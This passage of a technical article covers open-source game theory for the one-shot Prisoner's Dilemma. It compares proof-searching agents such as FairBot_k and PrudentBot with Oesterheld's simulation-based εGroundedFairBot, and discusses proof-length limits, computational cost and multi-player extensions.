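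One possible opponent for FairBot_k is a program that defects only if it can prove that its opponent's code is exactly CUPOD(k). FairBot_k has different code, so the program cooperates. But FairBot_k can cooperate only if it proves, within its own proof limit, that the program's proof search fails.

PrudentBot(k) is not among the twelve, but Duclaux and colleagues worked out its matches separately. The table gives selected results for large k. Every program uses the same limit, and the row program's move is listed first. Where a cell has several outcomes, the first holds if no proof that a search fails fits within the limit.

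| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot_k | CUPOD(k) | CIMCIC(k) | PrudentBot(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FairBot_k** | CC | DD | CC | DC | CC | DD or CC |
| **CUPOD(k)** | CC | DD | CD | DD | CD, CC or DD | CD or DD |
| **CIMCIC(k)** | CC | DD | CC | DC, CC or DD | CC | DD or CC |
| **PrudentBot(k)** | DC | DD | DD or CC | DC or DD | DD or CC | DD or CC |

If the proofs don't fit, PrudentBot(k) achieves mutual cooperation with none of the 14 programs that Duclaux and colleagues tried, including its own copy.

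### A larger limit or a stronger system

PrudentBot has difficulty because it uses the same proof system and the same limit for both searches. A larger limit for the DefectBot check should fix this. Pudlák's upper bound implies that a limit of k^c, for a suitable constant c, is large enough for the proof that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot.

FairBot_k must then prove, in only k symbols, that PrudentBot's much longer search succeeds. It needs only a general theorem that such proofs exist for every k, not the longer proof written out. Applying that theorem to a particular k takes O(lg k) symbols. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (Pudlák 2020) gives a similar result for finite extensions of a weak theory of arithmetic, showing that the weak theory can verify the polynomial-length consistency proofs. PA is not a finite extension of that theory, but it is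 much stronger, and the same approach should work there.

A designer could shorten PrudentBot's DefectBot check by running it in S+1, which is S with the added axiom that S is consistent. S+1 has a single proof that FairBot_k defects against DefectBot for every k, and substituting a particular k adds only O(lg k) symbols. The check therefore succeeds for all large k, and S can verify that it does. The bounded Löb theorem then implies that this PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot_k and, by the same argument, with a copy of itself. So for PrudentBot, LaVictoire and his co-authors seem to have been right that their theorems still hold under suitable limits. Duclaux and colleagues write that agents with limits have no stronger system to move to, which is true in their framework because every program there searches in S.

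Both repairs can still fail. If the DefectBot check runs in S with a fixed limit, Friedman's lower bound implies that it fails against FairBot_n once n is large enough, and both programs defect. If the check runs in S+1, this happens only when n has so many digits that the proof exceeds the limit. Making the limit allow for the length of the opponent's code would prevent this.

An opponent that searches in a stronger system is harder to check. If FairBot searched for proofs in PA+1 while the DefectBot check used PA, PrudentBot would need a proof in PA that PA+1 has no short contradiction. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) recounts Pudlák's conjecture that PA has no polynomial-length proofs of such statements. If he is right, no polynomial increase in the proof limit would be enough, and the check would have to use a stronger system too.

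## Whether the search is affordable, and simulation as an alternative

FairBot_k always halts, but its search could take far longer than anyone can wait. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are about 100^k strings of up to k characters, and the simplest version of the program checks them one by one. For k = 20, a computer checking a trillion strings a second would need about 3 × 10²⁰ years. Even then, 20 characters is far too short for a useful proof about another program. Critch and colleagues use limits of 10⁹ and 10¹² in their examples.

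Critch's theorem guarantees that a large enough k exists but doesn't give its value. In the invented example where k had to reach about 212,400, the number of possible strings has about 424,800 digits. A program that generated only grammatical proofs would skip most of these strings, but the number left would still grow exponentially with length.

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that simulates its opponent instead of searching for proofs. Critch and colleagues credit him with the objection that exhaustive proof search may take too much computation to be practical.

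### Trying the known proof first

Critch and colleagues reply that FairBot_k can check strings in any order, because the theorem concerns only whether a short enough proof exists. If the first string checked is the proof that two copies cooperate, both copies finish in "a tiny fraction of a second".

This works for opponents the programmer anticipated. But a stored proof about one particular program gives quick cooperation only with an exact copy of that program, which CliqueBot already achieved. FairBot_k could still recognise a differently written partner, but only by falling back on the slow search. No known method finds short proofs quickly in every case.

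A more flexible agent could store a proof of the bounded Löb theorem. It would then need to prove only that each new opponent is G-fair, meaning roughly that the opponent cooperates whenever there is a short enough proof that its partner will. An automated prover might manage this if the opponent's code is easy to analyse. Critch and colleagues expect real implementations to need heuristic search, like that in the proof assistants HOL and Coq. They acknowledge a trade-off between speed and how much the two programs may differ.

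Changing the order in which FairBot_k checks strings doesn't help when the search fails. There is no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so FairBot_k has to check all 100^k strings before it defects. If it stopped early, it would be a different program and might miss the proofs that Critch's theorem requires it to find.

A referee could instead set a deadline and count late programs as defectors, but this creates a loophole. Suppose an opponent wastes time until the deadline passes and then outputs C. FairBot_k may quickly find a proof that this opponent outputs C, and cooperate. The referee then counts the opponent as a defector, which earns it 3 points. To close the loophole, FairBot_k would have to look for a proof that its opponent cooperates before the deadline, and Critch's theorem doesn't directly cover that version.

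In 2022 Critch and colleagues posed the open problem of whether two copies of FairBot_k, using heuristic proof search, can reach mutual cooperation on an ordinary computer. They conjectured that they can, but nobody seems to have published such a run. The conjecture is plausible for identical programs, since someone could prepare the proof in advance. Critch and colleagues also asked how much the two implementations could differ and still cooperate, which looks like the harder question.

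The 2026 Lean work by Duclaux and colleagues doesn't settle whether the search is feasible. They call it "computationally impractical" and prove what the programs would do, rather than running them. FairBot_k could try the proof of cooperation first only if it had that proof written out in full.

### Simulating the opponent

The most obvious simulator runs its opponent's program against itself and copies the move. Two such programs never finish, because each keeps starting a new run of the other. Oesterheld's program, εGroundedFairBot, avoids this with a small probability ε of stopping:

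- With probability ε, it cooperates without looking at the opponent.
- Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against εGroundedFairBot and copies the resulting move.

When two copies meet, each run has probability ε of ending the chain of simulations. The chain goes beyond n runs with probability (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks to 0 as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. Its expected length is 1/ε runs, counting the original program. With ε = 0.05, that is 20 runs, and fewer than 1% of chains go beyond 100. The last program in the chain cooperates and all the others copy it, so both players always cooperate.

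Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. He also generalises the construction so that any strategy for a repeated two-player game that reacts only to the opponent's last move can become a program for the one-shot game.

With ε = 0.05, DefectBot earns 3 points in the 5% of matches where εGroundedFairBot cooperates and 1 point in the rest:

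0.05 × 3 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.10.

A player who switches to DefectBot therefore averages 1.10 points instead of the 2 from mutual cooperation. εGroundedFairBot averages 0.95 in this match, 0.05 less than it would get from mutual defection.

Randomising doesn't help the opponent either. An opponent that cooperates with probability q earns 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q on average. This payoff increases with q whenever ε is below 1/2, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. A smaller ε reduces the loss to DefectBot but lengthens the simulations. At ε = 0.001, the loss is 0.001 points, but a match between two copies takes each program about 1,000 runs on average.

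The program is only a few lines long, and Oesterheld has written a version in a dialect of Lisp. It can also play against code that is hard to analyse. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls simulation "more practical" than proof for this reason. Its example is a large neural network, which a program can run even if it can't prove anything about the network's output.

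### What simulation gives up

FairBot_k is unexploitable and halts against every opponent. εGroundedFairBot is exploitable, since it sometimes cooperates with DefectBot, and it usually runs forever if its opponent does.

Long chains can also prevent cooperation with opponents that limit their own running time. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which simulates its opponent for up to one second and defects if it has no answer by then. If ε is very small, BudgetBot can run out of time and defect against an εGroundedFairBot that would have copied its cooperation.

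The post proposed avoiding nested simulations by editing the opponent's code. This program finds each call in that code that would simulate the program itself and replaces the call with the answer C. It then cooperates if the edited opponent can no longer return D. εGroundedFairBot passes this test. But two copies of the new program defect against each other. They inspect code instead of simulating it, so neither contains a call to replace.

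Like FairBot_k, εGroundedFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot instead of exploiting it. Oesterheld told Filan that he wasn't sure how bad this is, because CooperateBot's author might have randomised between submitting it and submitting a second program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with CooperateBot. The second program would then defect against any program that exploits CooperateBot.

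In a real tournament, though, Oesterheld would expect many badly written entries and would try to exploit them. One way is to defect against any program that never reads its opponent's code, but he finds this unsatisfying and calls it a trick. Ideally, the program would check whether its opponent would cooperate even with a program that defects. It is unclear how to simulate that, since a version of the program that defects is a different program, and the opponent may respond to the difference.

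### More than two players

With three players, a program would naturally simulate both opponents. Each run then starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, or 1.9 when ε = 0.05, so simulations start faster than they end. Simulating only one opponent, chosen at random, reduces the number, but Cooper and colleagues give a game where this fails. In that game, one player has to punish whoever defects first, and a single simulation doesn't show whether the simulated player defected first or in response to someone else.

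The solution gives every program the same random list of numbers between 0 and 1. Let T be how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If T is 0, the program moves immediately. Otherwise it simulates every program, including itself, with the first number removed from the list, then with the first two removed, and so on up to T. Every simulation starts with a smaller T than the program that launched it, so they all end.

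Running this literally can take a lot of computation. With n players, the total number of runs is (n + 1)^T. For ε = 0.05, the average T is 19, and at that value three players require about 275 billion runs. But most of these repeat earlier runs with identical inputs, so an interpreter that stored the results would need only 57 distinct simulations.

Cooper and colleagues prove that these programs can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the others could limit them to. This requires the shared list. Without it, a player can occasionally defect at random, and the others' separate simulations may disagree about whether that player defected, which makes it hard for them to coordinate a punishment. The paper also shows that simulation without shared randomness can't sustain every outcome that programs like CliqueBot can.

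### When a prover meets a simulator

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) shows that proof search and simulation are compatible. Let A be the sentence "εGroundedFairBot cooperates with FairBot". If A has a proof, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does εGroundedFairBot, whether it cooperates at random or copies FairBot. PA can prove both steps, so it proves □A → A, and by Löb's theorem it proves A. FairBot finds the proof, and both programs cooperate.

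CIMCIC looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Against εGroundedFairBot, this proof doesn't require Löb's theorem, because the implication follows directly from εGroundedFairBot's code.

PrudentBot normally requires a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, but εGroundedFairBot cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. Oesterheld therefore changes PrudentBot to require only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. With ε = 0.05, they cooperate at θ = 0.95, but at θ = 0.96 PrudentBot defects and εGroundedFairBot cooperates only 5% of the time.

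The note's argument for FairBot ignores limits on proof length, but it carries over to FairBot_k for large k if the bounded Löb theorem replaces Löb's theorem. The same is true of PrudentBot(k) with the new threshold. Because εGroundedFairBot doesn't search for proofs, there is a short proof of what it does against DefectBot. This avoids the bounded consistency problem that leaves PrudentBot(k)'s match against FairBot_k unresolved.

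These matches can still take a lot of computation, even though the agents are compatible. When εGroundedFairBot simulates FairBot_k, it has to run FairBot_k's proof search, so the simulation is infeasible if the search is.

### Oesterheld's view in 2026

Oesterheld told Filan that he really likes the proof-based work, but asked, "in practice, what programs can one really prove things about?" Filan suggested that the proofs represent well-founded beliefs that agents might have about each other. Oesterheld agreed and called this a more metaphorical reading, in which the mathematical model differs somewhat from how cooperation would actually work.

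Filan objected that simulation seems wasteful. Two copies of εGroundedFairBot simulate each other about 1/ε times to reach an answer that was certain from the start, while the work of proving cooperation doesn't depend on ε. Oesterheld agreed, especially for small ε, but pointed out that a clever compiler could avoid most of the work. It could recognise the pattern and choose the length of the chain of simulations at random without running it, or determine that the answer is always C.

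Such a compiler would itself prove facts about the programs, though only of a few specific kinds. Filan proposed going further, with an agent that first searches for a proof and simulates its opponent if it can't find one. Oesterheld also expects combining proof search with ε-style simulation and shared randomness to sustain essentially the full range of outcomes available to programs like CliqueBot, but he knew of no paper that proves it.
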